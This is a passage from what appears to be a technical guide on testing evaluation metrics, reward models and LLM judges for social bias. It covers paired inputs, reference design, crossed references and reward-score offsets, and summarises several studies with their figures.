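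The largest increase, 162%, came from a fill-in-the-blank test. With the original template "X is Y", the model linked 21.1% of negative traits more strongly with male words than female ones. Across four rewordings, the average was 55.3%. This is closer to an even split of 50%, so it is misleading to call the change an increase in bias. But the results varied widely between rewordings. Changing "is" to "was" gave 71%, and changing it to "can be described as" gave 2.7%.

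Each of these headline percentages compares one template with the average of three or four others, so the exact values don't mean much. The changes in direction are better evidence, because a tester who started with a different wording would have reported the opposite bias.

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, found that such changes can also alter which model looks most biased. On the original Winogender sentences, a model based on SpanBERT appeared less biased than UnifiedQA, a small question-answering model. Adding a clause such as "who just returned from the beach" to describe the other person in the sentence reversed this order. On another benchmark, negating the verbs cut one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank against a second model. The beach clause seems harder to object to than some of their other edits, such as calling an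 engineer "cruel", which could reasonably affect whom a reader takes "he" to mean.

The choice of words for the slots also affects the results. Selvam and colleagues drew 100 random samples, each with a tenth of the benchmark's occupations, and the scores of three models overlapped so much that the models' ranking often depended on the sample.

These experiments used older and smaller models, but bias tests still disagree on newer ones. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten current models on several bias tests. For socioeconomic status, the tests' agreement on which models were most biased was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within what chance would produce. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which asking for a rating instead of a ranking made about as much difference as changing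 the applicants' names.

The remedy is to write several wordings for each item and report the result for each one as well as the average. The carpenter item could also read "The clerk needed a desk, so the carpenter made one for her", with "him" in the other version. If the version with "she" or "her" scores higher in every wording, the gap probably has something to do with clerks. If the higher-scoring version changes between wordings, the original 31-point gap may have more to do with that sentence. Three or four wordings should often be enough to expose a reversal, though not to estimate the average precisely. Filling more names into the same template doesn't help, since even two million sentences from one template test only one wording.

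### When only approximate pairs exist

Image pairs are harder to control than text pairs, where a tester can change one word and leave the rest alone. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested image scorers on three collections of pictures designed to differ only in characteristics such as race and gender. They acknowledge that the images often differ in other ways, such as earrings, facial hair or small details of the background. It isn't always clear whether to count these as confounds, because facial hair, for instance, is partly how viewers tell that a face is male.

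One way to learn from such pairs is to score the same images against many text prompts. A flaw in one picture should generally affect its score in the same direction each time. If the higher-scoring group changes with the prompt, image quality alone can't explain it. One scorer, VQAScore, ranked images of White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. Several scorers also tended to score images of women higher for occupations where most workers are women, and images of men higher where most are men. These patterns are fairly convincing despite the imperfect pairs.

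Two other scorers, HPS and ImageReward, ranked White people highest for both positive and negative descriptions. Abdel Magid and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for White subjects. They may be right, but we would expect the same pattern if the images of White people were slightly better pictures. The best reason to doubt that explanation is that the same ranking appeared in all three collections, which would all have to share the same flaw.

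### Reviewing the pairs by hand

Reviewers should read every pair, or a random sample if the set is large, before anyone runs the scorer. Otherwise it is tempting to look for faults only in the pairs that gave unwelcome results. Blodgett and colleagues recommend involving experts and people with experience of the harms in question, since crowdworkers may be too far removed from the purpose of the test. For each pair, the reviewers should ask:

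- Are the texts identical apart from the sensitive term and the grammar it requires, including capitals and punctuation?
- Did the swap change only the intended person, and leave quotations, titles and fixed phrases alone?
- Do both versions make sense, and would someone plausibly write either of them?
- Are the groups alternatives of the same kind, such as old and young, and not poor and white?
- Does anything left in the text, such as a name, a job history or a club, contradict the new term?
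- If names carry the signal, do readers recognise the intended group, and do the names for each group suggest a similar class and age?
- Does the reference, source or prompt favour one version?
- Was this version the original or the edit, and does each group supply about half of the originals across the set?
- Does the item have other wordings, and do they ask the same question?

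## Reference wording and word overlap

Even a well-matched pair can get unequal scores if the reference shares more wording with one candidate, so the tester has to choose the reference as carefully as the pair. *BERTScore is Unfair*, the source of the clerk and chief examples, gives every pair a single reference meant to favour neither candidate. It covers six sensitive attributes, with 62 to 396 pairs for each.

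The study tests ten metrics. Five mainly count shared words or characters: BLEU, ROUGE, chrF, NIST (a version of BLEU that gives some word sequences more weight) and METEOR (which also accepts synonyms and related word forms). The other five, BERTScore, MoverScore, BLEURT, PRISM and BARTScore, rely on language models.

### Four ways to write a neutral reference

| Method | Candidate | Reference |
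|---|---|---|
| Replace the pronoun with its noun | The CEO helped the nurse because she needed help | The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help |
| Drop the identity words | Old people put on weight and get fat | People put on weight and get fat |
| Replace them with a broader term | Taylor had to take care of the babies | Taylor had to take care of the people |
| Make the phrase more abstract | They were scared of Jamel because he was so tall | They were scared of Jamel because of him |

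Sun and colleagues use the pronoun method for gender and the other three for the remaining attributes. They drop identity words used as adjectives, replace those essential to the sentence, and use abstraction when neither works.

These references may not be neutral between the two candidates. "People" usually suggests adults, so it may be closer in meaning to "adults" than to "babies". Another item replaces "apartment" with "house", which would favour a paired word such as "mansion". A score gap on such a pair could come mostly from the choice of neutral word rather than from how the scorer treats the group.

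### Results by type of metric

The table shows each metric's average absolute gap on the study's rescaled range of 0 to 100.

| Metric | Gender | Race | Religion | Appearance | Age | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 2.35 | 2.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.21 | 0.12 | 1.02 | 2.01 | 3.83 | 3.40 |
| METEOR | 1.08 | 2.79 | 4.08 | 3.41 | 6.03 | 5.46 |
| NIST | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 2.20 | 1.43 |
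| chrF | 1.23 | 1.89 | 1.44 | 1.57 | 3.43 | 3.46 |
| BERTScore | 6.99 | 2.59 | 4.63 | 7.94 | 8.23 | 7.40 |
| MoverScore | 13.24 | 3.35 | 9.67 | 4.94 | 7.24 | 8.59 |
| BLEURT | 20.93 | 4.21 | 17.12 | 8.84 | 16.52 | 12.93 |
| PRISM | 7.13 | 1.97 | 6.79 | 7.48 | 6.69 | 4.85 |
| BARTScore | 9.47 | 1.67 | 4.70 | 6.38 | 3.83 | 3.47 |

The contrast is clearest for gender, where the gaps are below 1.3 for every word-overlap metric and range from about 7 to 21 for the model-based ones. The 21 is for BLEURT built on the RemBERT model, but the study's appendix reports larger gaps for BLEURT built on BERT-large (27.08) and BERT-base (29.97).

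*BERTScore is Unfair* concludes that model-based metrics generally show more bias on all six attributes. The averages for the two families support this, but METEOR has a larger gap for race than BERTScore, PRISM or BARTScore.

Sun and colleagues also conclude that the type of metric matters more than the language model inside it. Averaged over the six attributes, BERTScore's gap ranges from 5.13 to 6.30 across five language models, while BLEURT's ranges from 9.84 to 15.16 across four. The choice of model matters much more for gender alone, where BERTScore's gap ranges from 3.75 to 8.73 and BLEURT's is only 6.47 with the smallest version of BERT.

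In one MoverScore example from the study, "she" in the candidate matches "nurse" in the reference, while "he" matches "the". BERT's vector for "she" seems closer to "nurse" than its vector for "he" is, which would make the metric treat "she" as a better paraphrase. This is only one example, and the study has no similar analysis for BLEURT, PRISM or BARTScore, whose scores don't come from matching individual words.

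Newer metrics have similar problems. Zaranis and colleagues tested eleven translation metrics that don't use references, and most gave masculine translations higher scores when the English source didn't specify gender.

### Scoring direction

When BARTScore or PRISM predicts the candidate from the reference, the probability of "she" or "he" counts directly toward the score. We might expect the pronoun to affect the score less when the metric predicts the reference from the candidate, because the pronoun is then only part of the input.

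The gender results fit this explanation. With BART-large, BARTScore's average gap is 14.17 when the model predicts the candidate and 3.69 when it predicts the reference. With BART-base, the gaps are 6.50 and 2.47. Some of the difference may come from rescaling each direction separately. PRISM's reported gaps show a similar contrast (8.36 and 3.00), but five of the six figures in its candidate-prediction row also appear in a BERTScore row. This is probably a copying error, so the BARTScore results are better evidence.

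Sun and colleagues recommend predicting the reference, but this doesn't reduce the gap for every attribute. With BART-base, it gives larger gaps for age (7.10 against 6.51) and physical appearance (8.44 against 7.59). It also makes the metric somewhat less accurate. The average correlation with human ratings of translations is 0.744 with BART-large, compared with 0.763 for the usual average of both directions, and 0.726 with BART-base, compared with 0.775.

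### Why counting words can look fair

The near-zero gender gaps for BLEU and ROUGE follow almost automatically from the neutral references. In the clerk item, the reference contains neither "she" nor "he", so each candidate has one word that doesn't match. BLEU would give the same score to "because refrigerator needed a desk", so a tie here shows only that BLEU scores all unmatched words alike.

Gao and Wan found the same pattern with captions whose references contained no gendered words. Two other word-matching metrics, TER and ROUGE-SU4, tied on every pair, as BLEU did. METEOR tied on 85% of the larger set, and probably did not tie on the rest because it also matches synonyms and word forms.

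The ties disappear when the reference contains one of the terms. Take the ten-word sentence "The new manager said that he would visit the office", and a second candidate with "she". A simple word-overlap score is unigram F1, the harmonic mean of the share of candidate words found in the reference and the share of reference words found in the candidate. Suppose the reference matches the candidates except possibly for the pronoun:

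| Pronoun in the reference | "he" candidate | "she" candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| she | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| they | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

BLEU penalizes the mismatch more heavily because one wrong word also breaks the longer sequences that contain it. Against the "he" reference, the "she" candidate matches 9 of 10 words, 7 of 9 two-word sequences, 5 of 8 three-word sequences and 3 of 7 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is the fourth root of the product of these fractions, about 0.66, while the "he" candidate gets 1. BLEU would produce this gap of 0.34 even if it treated all words alike.

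Such a penalty is fair if the source settles the manager's gender. If not, it reflects only the reference writer's choice.

This matters in translation because many references have to use either masculine or feminine forms. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) scores translations of English sentences with ambiguous gender against masculine and feminine references. The average score on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts word pieces, is more than 8 points lower with the feminine references. A larger follow-up, *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024), reports an average chrF score 12.24 points higher with masculine references. The translations are the same in each comparison, so the references cause the difference. Both papers use this difference to show that translation systems tend to produce masculine forms. It also means that BLEU can score masculine and feminine translations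 equally against neutral references and still penalise feminine translations in ordinary use.

### Word overlap in model-based metrics

Model-based metrics are supposed to recognise paraphrases, so a shared word ought to matter less to them. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, tested this by fitting a linear regression to each metric's scores:

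score = α × meaning + β × syntax + γ × word overlap + δ × word form + error

Human ratings measure meaning, a comparison of sentence structures measures syntax, the share of matching single words measures overlap, and a set of adjusted word vectors measures word form. All the variables are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.61 for overlap means that an increase of one standard deviation in overlap is associated with an increase of 0.61 standard deviations in the score when the other variables stay fixed.

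| Metric | Meaning, translations | Overlap, translations | Meaning, similarity dataset | Overlap, similarity dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| MoverScore | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

BERTScore and MoverScore depend more on word overlap than on meaning in both datasets, while BLEURT does the opposite. The regression probably understates the role of meaning, because human ratings are noisy and overlap can capture some of the meaning they miss.

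An experiment with altered sentences supports the same conclusion. Kaster and colleagues compared each original sentence with a paraphrase that shared few of its words and a scrambled version that shared nearly all of them. For example, they scrambled the headline "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California" by changing "lobster dive" to "dive lobster". On 1,452 such sets, the metrics scored the scrambled versions clearly higher than the paraphrases. In a second experiment with 100 sets, where the paraphrases also shared most of their words with the originals, the metrics tended to favour the paraphrases slightly.

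Later work on translation metrics found the same problem. *ACES* includes items with one wrong translation ("crumbs") and two correct ones, one that copies a word from the reference ("claws") and one that uses a synonym ("talons"). The *ACES* team ran its full set on the metrics entered in a 2023 competition and concluded that metrics that use references still relied on surface overlap.

But word overlap can also help a scorer catch errors. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) found that chrF beat neural metrics on some *ACES* categories, particularly text in the wrong language or with faulty punctuation, and argued that neural metrics should give more weight to matching word sequences. A scorer that ignored exact words might also miss a wrong pronoun when the source makes gender clear. A bias test therefore needs to separate the credit for matching the reference from any preference for one group's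 term.

### Crossing the references

One solution is to score both candidates against two references, one containing term A and the other containing term B. Suppose each score is the sum of three parts:

- q, the credit for everything the two candidates share
- p, the scorer's preference for the candidate's term, written p(A) or p(B)
- m, a bonus if the candidate's term appears in the reference, written m(A) or m(B)

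The signed gap, A minus B, is then:

With reference A: p(A) − p(B) + m(A)

With reference B: p(A) − p(B) − m(B)

Average: p(A) − p(B) + [m(A) − m(B)] / 2

If the two bonuses are equal, averaging the gaps cancels them and leaves only the preference. For example, with a preference of 0.03 for A and a bonus of 0.10 for either match, the gaps are +0.13 and −0.07, which average to 0.03. Half the difference between the gaps is 0.10, the bonus.

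Translation researchers had already used part of this design. *Gender in Danger?* (2020) tests whether a system's output uses the right gender forms by pairing each correct reference with a wrong one that differs only in its gender-marked words. Testing a scorer also requires a second candidate.

*Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues, 2023) tests translation systems, but it also reports scores for all four combinations of translation and reference gender. LLaMA-2 was prompted for a masculine and a feminine translation of each English sentence, and both were scored against masculine and feminine references. The gaps below are masculine minus feminine, averaged over nine languages. BLEU and chrF use a scale of 0 to 100. COMET, a trained metric that also uses the source sentence, and BLEURT give scores mostly between 0 and 1.

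| Metric | Masculine reference | Feminine reference | Crossed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +9.79 | −9.43 | +0.18 |
| chrF | +4.70 | −4.60 | +0.05 |
| COMET | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| BLEURT | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

A tester with only masculine references would have found an average BLEU gap of nearly 10 points in favour of masculine translations. Crossing removes almost all of this average gap, but the crossed gap is still −3.84 for Catalan and +3.15 for Russian.

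These remaining gaps don't show that the metrics are biased. LLaMA-2 wrote both translations, so they may differ in quality or in words unrelated to gender. The COMET result could be due to rounding, since Sánchez and colleagues report its scores to only two decimal places. The same calculation would be much more informative with carefully edited pairs.

### When the bonuses fail to cancel

Terms of different lengths can receive different bonuses for matching the reference. *Beyond Binary Gender* (2024) points out that BLEU tends to favour longer identity terms, such as "trans woman". The effect also appears with unigram F1. Suppose a sentence has nine words besides the identity term, and five of them match the reference. A candidate with "lesbian" scores 0.600 against its own reference, while one with "trans woman" scores 0.636 against its own. Each scores 0.476 against the other's reference.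 The crossed gap is −0.018, a small advantage for the longer term that is unrelated to its meaning.

Some gendered words also have no one-to-one counterpart. If a masculine candidate uses "his" where the reference uses "him", the words don't match, but in the feminine versions both become "her" and match. Gao and Wan swapped gender in both the summaries and their references, and traced unexpected changes in ROUGE to this problem. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and human ratings of coherence fell from 0.547 to 0.509.

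Other sentences cannot be crossed at all, because their wording does not change with the speaker's gender. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* gives the example "I am a wealthy person", which is "Soy una persona rica" in Spanish. The adjective "rica" is feminine to agree with the noun "persona", whatever the speaker's gender.

LLM judges have a different problem, which is that the answer a judge would itself give can affect how much credit a candidate earns for matching the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. They wrote a candidate to match each reference and instructed the judges to mark candidates by the reference provided. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the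 replacements. The biggest losses came from rejecting candidates that matched the replacement. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given. GPT-5's accuracy fell much less, from 97.6% to 95.3%.

By analogy, a judge that associated nurses with women might give less credit for matching "he" than for matching "she". Lee and colleagues swapped factual answers, so their results show only that this could happen. This difference in credit would be a form of bias. The crossed average combines half of the difference with any general preference, so it is better to report all four scores.

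Other judges follow a changed reference closely. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), four LLM judges checked values that a model had passed to other software. When the reference contained a wrong value, their acceptance rate for correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points on two benchmarks. A third benchmark, where the wrong values came from a fixed rule, gave different results. If judges follow gendered words in the same way, a single gendered reference could produce a large gap even if the judges had no preference for that gender.

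Cancellation can also hide a bias that the tester wants to find. Suppose the two references are exact copies of the two candidates. BERTScore gives any text compared with itself the maximum score, and it gives the same score when the candidate and reference are swapped. The average gap is therefore zero, however the metric treats the two terms. The same is true of unigram F1. To avoid this, the references should paraphrase the candidates, for example "The manager, who is new, promised that he would come to the office". They must differ from each other only in the sensitive term.

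### Choosing a reference design

The pronoun in the clerk item has no exact match in the neutral reference, so its association with "clerk" can affect the score. With this reference, BERTScore's gap was 31 points. If the same pair were scored against crossed references that were copies of the candidates, the gap would be zero, because each candidate would match one reference exactly and lose the same amount on the other. A neutral reference is therefore better for detecting stereotyped associations between a term and the rest of the sentence, while crossed references are better for checking whether a scorer favours one term when real references often contain one or the other.

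Supplying both gendered references at once is closer to how some developers use metrics. If the scorer keeps the better of the two results, each candidate is effectively compared with the reference that matches its gender. The gap becomes p(A) − p(B) + m(A) − m(B), so any difference between the bonuses counts in full, which is twice its weight in the crossed average. BLEU has a similar effect because it pools the word sequences from both references. In the data from Sánchez and colleagues, BLEU with both references favours the feminine translations by 1.29 points, while the crossed average favours the masculine ones by 0.18.

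Adding a reference may also change scores little if the system being scored mostly writes one gendered form. In *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, using both references raised scores by only 0.7 points over the masculine reference alone.

*Beyond Binary Gender* avoids the matching problem by deleting correctly translated identity terms from both the output and the reference before calculating BLEU. This is reasonable for judging the rest of a translation, but it would not work in a paired test, because deleting the only words that differ makes the candidates identical.

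If resources allow, a tester can run the same pairs with a neutral reference and with two gendered paraphrases of it. A gap that appears only with the neutral reference probably comes from how the scorer relates the term to the neutral wording. If the crossed average over the two gendered references shows a gap in the same direction, and the terms have similar lengths and forms, a more general preference is more likely.

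## Scorers that use no reference

A scorer that uses no reference needs another input that specifies what the candidate should do. A quality estimation metric uses the source sentence, a reward model uses the user's prompt, and an LLM judge uses the task, usually with a rubric that lists the qualities to look for.

The text surrounding the candidates, such as the rubric, must be identical for both. Suppose a tester changes "he" to "she" throughout an interview transcript and also in the rubric, so that "Did he answer the question?" becomes "Did she answer the question?" An LLM judge might react to either change, so the tester could not tell which one caused a gap in scores. Writing "the applicant" in the rubric for both versions avoids the problem.

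### Why reward scores don't compare across prompts

With reward models, changing the prompt causes a further problem, because training compares only responses to the same prompt. It usually minimises this loss:

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

Here r is the score, x the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. E is an average over the training pairs. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into the probability that people would prefer y⁺.

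Now add a number c(x) to every score under prompt x, choosing a different number for each prompt. The difference inside the loss becomes:

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The added number cancels, so the loss stays the same whatever c(x) is. Suppose a reward model gives two responses scores of 3.0 and 2.0, whether the prompt mentions a woman or a man. A second model gives them 8.0 and 7.0 when the prompt mentions a woman, and its scores match the first model's everywhere else. Both models fit the training data equally well, and both score the first response 1.0 higher than the second, which corresponds to a 73% chance that people would prefer it. But the second model scores each response 5 points higher under the woman's prompt than under the man's, while the first model shows no gap.

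A raw score gap therefore has a definite meaning only between candidates under the same prompt. Gaps across prompts need not be random, though, because a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so similar prompts probably get similar constants. A constant that keeps favouring one group needs some explanation other than people preferring those responses, since nobody compared responses across prompts.

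### The same response under two prompts

Demir and colleagues measured how much the prompt alone can change a score. They sampled 16 responses from a small language model to each prompt in their invariant pairs, in which the user's or subject's race or gender should not affect the answer. They kept only responses containing no words that their swapping rules would change, so the text was identical under both prompts. They then scored each response under both prompts with a version of Skywork.

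The same response scored 0.243 higher on average under the "white" prompt than under the "black" one, and 0.236 higher under the "male" prompt than under the "female" one. The direction was fairly consistent, with the white prompt giving the higher score in 69.0% of comparisons and the male prompt in 73.8%. But the size of the gap depended on which prompt the response was originally written for:

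| Score gap for identical responses | Race (white minus black) | Gender (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Written for the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |
| Average of the two | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Half the difference between the two | 0.089 | 0.146 |

These numbers separate into a constant advantage k for the white prompt and a bonus b that a response gets under the prompt it was written for. A response written for the white prompt has a gap of k + b, and one written for the black prompt has a gap of k − b. The average of the two gaps is k, about 0.24 for both race and gender. Half their difference is b, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

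The constant k is exactly the kind of quantity that training leaves undetermined. The bonus b is different, as rearranging its definition shows. Write W and B for the two prompts, and y_W and y_B for responses written for each:

2b = [r(W, y_W) − r(W, y_B)] − [r(B, y_W) − r(B, y_B)]

Each bracket compares two responses under one prompt, so any constants cancel. The loss treats score differences as log-odds, so a value of 2b near 0.18 means that switching from the black prompt to the white one raises the odds of preferring y_W over y_B by about 20%. For gender, the increase is about 34%.

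Only the bonus can affect training with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Demir and colleagues used. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. Adding 0.24 to every reward also raises the average by 0.24, so the subtraction cancels it. The bonus does not cancel because it raises the rewards of some responses relative to others for the same prompt, which encourages the model to write differently for each group of people. The results after training fit this account. Under a given group's prompt, responses written for that group and responses adapted from the other group had nearly the same reward distribution before training, and GRPO moved the distributions apart.

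The constant could still matter in other uses. A developer who kept every response scoring above 5, whatever the prompt, would keep somewhat more responses to white and male prompts.

The simplest bias test keeps one neutral prompt and changes the response. To test whether a reward model favours different advice for different people, the tester can score two responses under two prompts and report the equivalent of 2b. Reporting only the average gap between prompts would mix a possible bias with an arbitrary constant.

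### Quality estimation metrics

A translation metric that compares a candidate only with its source has no gendered reference to match, so the overlap problem in reference-based metrics can't explain its preferences. Zaranis and colleagues tested seven neural metrics built for quality estimation and four general language models prompted to give a score from 0 to 100. The masculine and feminine candidates came mainly from MT-GenEval's matched professional translations in eight languages.

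When the English source left gender open, most of the metrics scored masculine translations significantly higher than feminine ones in most languages. The gap grew with model size in the CometKiwi family, and also from Mistral 7B to Gemma 2 9B to Llama 3.1 70B. The two MetricX models came closest to equal scores and showed no significant difference for German. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that this is because MetricX's training included artificial examples in which human translations had perfect scores. If so, the near-equal scores may reflect only that both candidates are professional translations, and not that MetricX is fairer.

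They also compared gendered translations with gender-neutral ones in Italian, Spanish and German. Every scorer except MetricX and Mistral 7B gave the gendered version significantly higher scores, with the largest difference in Spanish. Because these pairs are less closely matched, the difference could reflect unusual sentence structure rather than the absence of gender.

The remaining tests used English sources that make the gender clear, either in the sentence itself or in the preceding one. The metrics were not designed to take a preceding sentence as input, so Zaranis and colleagues added it in front of both the source and the candidate translation. For the neural metrics, they tried both leaving the candidate's added sentence in English and machine-translating it into the target language.

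The table gives Φ (the error rate on feminine sources divided by the error rate on masculine ones) and the error rates themselves for the tests with a preceding sentence.

| Scorer | Φ, clue in sentence | Errors, English context (masc. / fem.) | Φ | Errors, translated context (masc. / fem.) | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 1.70 | 32% / 25% | 0.84 | 10% / 28% | 6.68 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 1.18 | 30% / 26% | 0.92 | 9% / 24% | 5.09 |
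| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 0.87 | 9% / 19% | 2.20 | 8% / 19% | 4.85 |
| xCOMET XL | 1.81 | 11% / 45% | 4.53 | 9% / 37% | 7.03 |
| xCOMET XXL | 1.32 | 7% / 32% | 4.97 | 9% / 30% | 5.47 |
| MetricX 23 L | 1.25 | 46% / 33% | 0.73 | 28% / 39% | 1.53 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 1.19 | 17% / 26% | 1.54 | 24% / 32% | 1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.16 | 38% / 81% | 2.20 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 31% / 81% | 2.71 | – | – |
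| Mistral 7B | 1.13 | 79% / 96% | 1.22 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.15 | 24% / 61% | 2.64 | – | – |

Φ is the average of eight language ratios, so it can differ a lot from the ratio of the average error rates. For CometKiwi 22 with translated context, the average error rates are 28% and 10%, a ratio of 2.8, but Φ is 6.68. The language ratios it averages include 0.81 for Arabic and 10.82 for Russian. The error rates give a better idea of the size of the problem.

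Translating the context made CometKiwi 22 more accurate overall, but the gain came entirely from masculine sources, where the error rate fell from 32% to 10%. On feminine sources it rose slightly, from 25% to 28%. Both candidates had the same context, so the comparison met the basic requirement, but the context may not have been neutral. Zaranis and colleagues suspect that the machine translation pushed the metrics toward masculine forms. A translated sentence with masculine endings could favour a masculine candidate much as a masculine reference does. Replacing the original translation system with Google Translate gave similar results, but Google Translate could have the same tendency. Anyone using machine-translated context in a bias test should check it for gendered words.

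The ratios for clues within the sentence are closer to 1, and some depend on few errors. CometKiwi 23 XXL was wrong on only 7% of items, and its Φ of 0.87 was the only average below 1. When Zaranis and colleagues replaced the professional translations with output from Google Translate, keeping only pairs with the correct gender and similar quality, CometKiwi 23 XXL's Φ rose to 1.62. About half the pairs passed this filter, leaving perhaps a dozen errors per gender in each language. All seven neural metrics had an average Φ above 1 on the machine translations, which is better evidence than the exact value for any one of them.

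A preference for masculine forms can lead to unequal error rates. Suppose a scorer gives a bonus m to the form that fits the source and a bonus p to any masculine form. The right translation then outscores the wrong one by m + p on a masculine source but by only m − p on a feminine source, so the scorer chooses wrongly on feminine sources whenever p is larger than m.

A tie between p and m also counts as an error. Ties matter most for the language models, which mostly gave scores of 85, 90, 95 or 100. When the clue was in the preceding sentence, GPT-4o was wrong on 44% of items, including ties on 38%, so it scored the wrong form higher on about 6%. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on 61%, including ties on 55%. These models often gave the correct feminine form the same score as the masculine one, which is a different fault from scoring the masculine form higher.

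### Adding a group statement to a response

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) used a much blunter edit on reward models. They put a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of an otherwise identical response and left the user's prompt unchanged.

Their reward models read both responses in a single template, whereas standard ones score each response separately. To compare responses A and B, the model scores the template once with A first and once with B first, and the order with the higher score decides the winner. The measure of bias is how often one version of a response beats another version of the same response. An unbiased model would choose each version half the time.

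The main example is a reward model built from Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice from Reddit, where upvotes show which answers people preferred:

| Versions of the same answer | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| "I am a woman." against no added sentence | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." against no added sentence | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman." against "I am a man." | 90.5% |
| "I am black." against no added sentence | 99.4% |
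| "I am white." against no added sentence | 90.6% |
| "I am black." against "I am white." | 79.4% |

Comparing an answer that includes a personal statement with one that doesn't measures the effect of adding any such statement as well as the effect of the group it names. Both gender statements beat the plain answer by a wide margin, so most of that 98.8% can't be specific to women. Comparing "woman" with "man" isolates the effect of the group word much better, since the rest of the sentence stays the same.

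A win rate shows how consistently a model favors one version, but not by how much. A model that always scored one version 0.001 higher would have a win rate of 100%. Kumar and colleagues therefore checked whether the added sentences could outweigh real differences in quality, using pairs in which people had preferred one answer. Without the added sentences, the model chose the preferred answer 79.05% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." only to the worse answer cut this by 18 percentage points, while adding it only to the better answer raised it by 9. With "I am a man." on the better answer and "I am a woman." on the worse one, accuracy fell by 9 points. Putting the same gender statement on both answers changed accuracy by less than half a point, so the presence of an extra sentence doesn't by itself explain the larger changes. On another Reddit forum, about human resources, putting the man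 statement on the better answer and the woman statement on the worse one reduced accuracy to 47.08%, slightly worse than guessing.

These preferences varied with the training data. On the Reddit datasets, models generally ranked the black statement highest, followed by the Hispanic statement, the white statement, and no statement. On Anthropic's dataset of machine-written responses, the usual order was nearly the reverse, with no statement and "I am white." at the top and "I am black." at the bottom. Kumar and colleagues think that a personal statement looks unnatural in a machine-written answer. This would explain why no statement ranks high on that dataset, but not why "I am white." ranks above "I am black."

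They also tested the underlying language models before any preference training, by asking them directly which response was better. Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred the "white" statement to the "Hispanic" one, while Falcon-7B had the opposite preference. After training on the Reddit data, the models' preferences became much more alike. This is good evidence that the preference data, and not just the original model, shaped the bias.

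The test isolates the effect of an explicit claim about the writer on a reward model's score. It gives little evidence about the effect of users mentioning their own gender in a prompt, or of subtler signals such as dialect. An AI assistant would also rarely begin an answer with "I am a woman.", so the large percentages are better evidence of what can change these models' scores than of how often such changes occur.

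### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, removed nearly all of the surrounding text by scoring single tokens. They used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The prompt was always the same, so score offsets that differ between prompts could not affect the ranking within a model.

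The two models that Christian and colleagues discuss most closely both gave words for minority groups some of their lowest scores. The model with two billion parameters gave "blacks" −9.25, and the one with three billion gave "homosexuals" −11.31, the second-lowest score in its vocabulary. Each score is about 2.8 standard deviations below that model's average for the tokens that all ten models share.

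These scores are worrying, but they don't measure bias the way a matched pair would. Neither "blacks" nor "homosexuals" is a natural answer to the question. The two-billion-parameter model also gave "pathologist" −9.25, and most of the three-billion-parameter model's lowest scores went to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues found that the models tended to score common words higher, so part of any difference between two words' scores may come from how common the words are.

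Comparing the models with people helps to some extent. Christian and colleagues took rankings from a website where more than 12,000 visitors had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts, then had the reward models score the same items with a slightly different prompt. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the website's users and 6,591st on average for the models. The users were not a representative sample and also saw pictures, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large drop.

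Christian and colleagues suspect that training to avoid harmful output is responsible, because words for minority groups may appear unusually often in responses that raters reject. This explanation fits the results of their search for the lowest-scoring two-token answers, where "Jews" appeared in one answer to a question about the greatest thing ever and in another to a question about the worst thing ever. If the model simply associated the group with bad things, it should have scored the word higher as an answer to the second question. It seems instead to have penalised any mention of the group, although the other token in each answer was a piece of computer code, which probably also lowered the score.

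The full rankings would also allow proper paired tests. If each word is a single token, a tester could look up "women" and "men", or "Muslims" and "Christians", under the same prompt and subtract one score from the other. The difference would show how the model scores the words on their own, without other content interacting with them.

### Two ways for an LLM judge to grade

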